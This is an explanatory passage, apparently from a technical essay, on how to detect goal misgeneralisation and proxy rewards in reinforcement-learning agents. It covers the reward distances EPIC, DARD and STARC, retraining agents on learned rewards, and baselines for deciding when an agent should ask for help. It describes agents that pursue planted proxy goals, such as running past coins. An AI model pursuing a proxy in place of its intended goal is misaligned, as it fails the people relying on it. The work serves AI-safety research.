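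The value of these warnings depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose a false warning does 1 unit of harm and a missed one does c. The total harm is then 30 + 5c with the method, 65 if every pipeline is flagged and 35c if none are. The method does the least harm only if c is between 1 and 7. If a miss is a hundred times as bad as a false warning, developers would do better to treat every pipeline as suspect. A set that contains every compatible reward would also lead them to do this, so a low rate of missed warnings means little by itself.

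The share of warnings that are correct also depends on the share of true cases in the experiment. If only 5 of every 100 real pipelines misgeneralise and the two error rates stay the same, the method flags about 48 of the 100, four of them correctly. Only 9% of its warnings would then be correct, compared with half in the experiment.

Calibration alone can be uninformative here too. If 35% of pipelines misgeneralise, a forecaster who gives every pipeline a 35% chance is perfectly calibrated but can't tell one pipeline from another. The average squared error of that forecast is 0.228. Giving flagged pipelines 50% and the others 12.5% lowers the error to 0.194, a reduction of only 15%.

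### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Since the experimenters know the intended reward and the planted proxy, they can also compare an inferred reward directly with each. Subtracting one function's values from the other's doesn't work, because rewards that look very different can lead to the same behaviour. In the earlier example with two states, A and B, potential shaping turned a reward of 0 for moving from A to B into −90 without changing the best policy.

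The usual alternative is to train an agent on the inferred reward and see how it behaves. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains why this can also mislead. If a person prefers A to B to C but the inferred reward ranks them A, C, B, an agent will correctly go to A. It will go to C, the worst option, only when A is out of reach. An agent can also fail because its training went badly, even if the reward was right.

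Their own measure is called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first removes the effect of shaping. Let m(s) be the average reward for a step from state s, taken over random actions and random next states, and let M be the average of m(s) over all states. The corrected reward is

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM.

The distance then depends on the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards over a chosen collection of steps:

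distance = √((1 − ρ)/2).

This is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. Using a correlation also removes differences of scale. The table applies the correction to the two-state example with γ = 0.9.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original, corrected | Shaped, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | −0.225 | −0.225 |
| A to B | 0 | −90 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
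| Stay in B | 1 | 11 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| B to A | 0 | 100 | −0.725 | −0.725 |

The uncorrected columns have a correlation of only 0.05, but the corrected ones are identical, so the EPIC distance is 0.

The choice of steps on which to compare rewards is crucial for finding proxies. Gleave and colleagues tested this with what was effectively a planted proxy, in a maze where the agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. Their "Mirage" reward matches the true one except near an out-of-the-way spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does. Its measured distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on an expert's steps, 0.017 on random steps, and 0.397 on a mixture of the two. An agent trained on Mirage scored −30.4, compared with −5.2 for one trained on the true reward.

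The same thing happens in the corridor. Suppose the agent arrives in each cell equally often, and the coin is in cell 2 for a share q of the steps and in cell 5 for the rest. Without the shaping correction, the distance between "reach the coin" and "reach the right wall" is √(0.625q). That is 0 when the coin is always in cell 5, 0.08 when it is in cell 2 for 1% of steps, and 0.56 when it is there for half of them. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits the loss from pursuing the wrong reward, even under different dynamics, provided the comparison includes every step that the best policies for the two rewards would take.

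### Impossible steps and moved coins

EPIC's correction averages rewards over random pairs of states, including many that no agent could move between. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A handwritten formula may give a sensible reward for that step, but a neural network that was not trained on anything like it will give an arbitrary one. Because that reward is included in the average, the error also affects the corrected rewards for ordinary steps.

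In a test with a simulated robot arm, EPIC gave a reward learned from comparisons a slightly smaller distance from the true reward (0.165) than one fitted to reward labels (0.182). But agents trained on the comparison-based reward scored 32.8, while those trained on the label-based reward scored 82.3, about the same as agents trained on the true reward. Wulfe and colleagues propose DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which uses a model of the environment to average over next states that could really follow. DARD ordered the two rewards correctly, with a distance of 0.064 for the comparison-based reward and 0.050 for the label-based one.

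DARD assumes that the dynamics will stay similar after deployment. It also does poorly where neighbouring steps have nearly the same reward, because noise in the learned reward then dominates the comparison. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) continues this work for data that covers only a few of the possible steps.

A test of proxies that avoids unfamiliar steps could miss the differences it is meant to detect, since the intended reward and the proxy differ only on steps missing from the training data. Teleporting robots and moved coins are both unfamiliar, but only moved coins will occur after deployment. Experimenters should therefore run DARD on steps from the held-out environments, with a model of how those environments work. If a candidate network gives arbitrary rewards there, the large distance is correct, because the network's rewards are not useful in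 those situations.

A small distance can be misleading even when the collection of steps is well chosen. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance built like EPIC is *sound*, so a small distance doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to what the agent's choices can affect. Suppose an agent always has two buttons, and each sends it to room X or room Y with equal probability, so it can't influence which room it reaches. Two rewards both give 100 for X and −100 for Y, but one adds 1 for pressing the left button and the other adds 1 for pressing the right. Their EPIC distance is about 0.005, yet their best policies are opposites. Distances can quickly sort many candidates, but they can't replace tests of behaviour.

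### Training new agents on an inferred reward

An inferred reward can also appear to work only because of the agent that helped produce it. In a common method of learning from comparisons, an agent called the sampler trains on the current reward, a judge compares stretches of its behaviour, and the program updates the reward to fit the judge's choices. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze the final reward, used it to train a new agent, the relearner, from scratch, and scored both agents by the true reward.

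McKinney and colleagues ran an experiment on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with 2,000 comparisons per run. They varied how much the sampler trained between rounds of comparisons, for a total of 1 to 8 million steps. For each total, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents, called relearners, on each. Samplers with more training performed better, but the relearners performed worse. After 8 million steps, the comparisons came mostly from good running, so the reward contained little information about how to get from bad running to good. The researchers suspect that this left new agents without useful guidance.

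Another experiment used a 20×20 grid divided into two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The samplers seldom went outside, and the reward networks gave some outside squares a high reward by accident. With a single network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When the team averaged five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler, because averaging shrank the accidental rewards.

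Gleave and colleagues had found a similar gap with rewards inferred from demonstrations. Agents trained while two such rewards were being learned scored −5.4 and −5.1 in the maze, but new agents trained on the finished rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7. Joselowitz and colleagues, and then Bou and colleagues, have since applied this check to language models, using the rewards they recovered to tune models that had not been tuned before.

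Retraining and reward distance can also give conflicting results. In a 10×10 grid, McKinney and colleagues found that the EPIC distance from the true reward began to rise after 400,000 steps of sampler training, while the relearners continued to do well. All their experiments used simple rewards and simulated judges, and they caution that the remedies may not work in larger systems.

When the environment is too large to work out the best policy exactly, experimenters can find out what each candidate reward predicts by freezing it, training several agents on it, and seeing where they go in the held-out levels. These agents should train in varied levels. If the coin were always at the right-hand end during training, an agent given the coin reward could also misgeneralise, and the experimenters would wrongly conclude that the coin reward predicts running past coins. Experimenters must also train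 agents on each candidate separately, because averaging five networks would merge the alternatives that the set is supposed to keep apart.

### Baselines to beat

The simplest baseline for warnings before deployment is to flag as many pipelines as the inference method does, but at random. A better baseline is a checklist that flags a pipeline whenever an obvious feature of the goal, such as its position or colour, never varies in training. Developers could also train a few pilot agents using little compute and watch how they behave in varied levels. If an inference method doesn't give better warnings than these pilots for the same amount of compute, there is little reason to use it for that purpose.

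Random chance has been hard to beat for warnings during deployment. Trinh and colleagues let a CoinRun agent ask an expert agent, which had trained with moved coins, to choose its next action. They ran each method of deciding when to ask on 1,000 levels and compared results at equal rates of asking. Five methods had the agent ask when its action probabilities suggested that it was unsure. Others used Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns what training observations look like and scores how far a new one is from them.

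Every method got more coins than the agent did alone. But asking for help at random, with the same probability at every step, clearly beat the five methods based on uncertainty and roughly matched the anomaly detectors. Agents using the uncertainty methods mostly asked after they had reached the right-hand wall and found no coin, while random requests often came early enough to help.

Two further systems, trained on the test levels to learn when to ask, did far better than all of these. One received the screen as input and asked in 11.4% of steps with the coin in view and never without it. The other received only the agent's internal features and asked more often when the coin was absent (13.4%) than when it was present (6.1%), because it had learned to ask near ledges. Their results show how much room for improvement there is, but training on the test levels gave them an unfair advantage.

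In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut reports results from a 2026 follow-up by Czempin and colleagues, in which the expert takes over for the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. The two best methods in CoinRun were simple. In one, the agent asked when its most likely action had a low probability, and in the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step. An ensemble and Deep SVDD did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to ask.

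Asking for help with a fixed probability at each step works like a time limit. If the probability is 1%, an agent that gets the coin after 30 steps has asked in 26% of runs, while one that has been stuck at the wall for 300 steps has asked in 95%, so the agents that need help most nearly always get it. Plaut points out that this works only because reaching the wall does no harm in CoinRun, and suggests a version where the agent dies if it achieves the wrong goal.

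That version would be a good test for a candidate set. The agent could ask for help whenever the candidates recommend different actions. In the corridor, it would ask in cell 3 as soon as the coin appears in cell 2. Asking only after signs of failure would be too late. Experimenters should again compare the results with random requests at the same rate, and they should use more than one game. *YRC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for deciding when to call on an expert, has 19 environments, 11 of them from the same family of games as CoinRun. It also includes simulated experts, so experimenters could run the comparison without paying people to answer the agent's questions.
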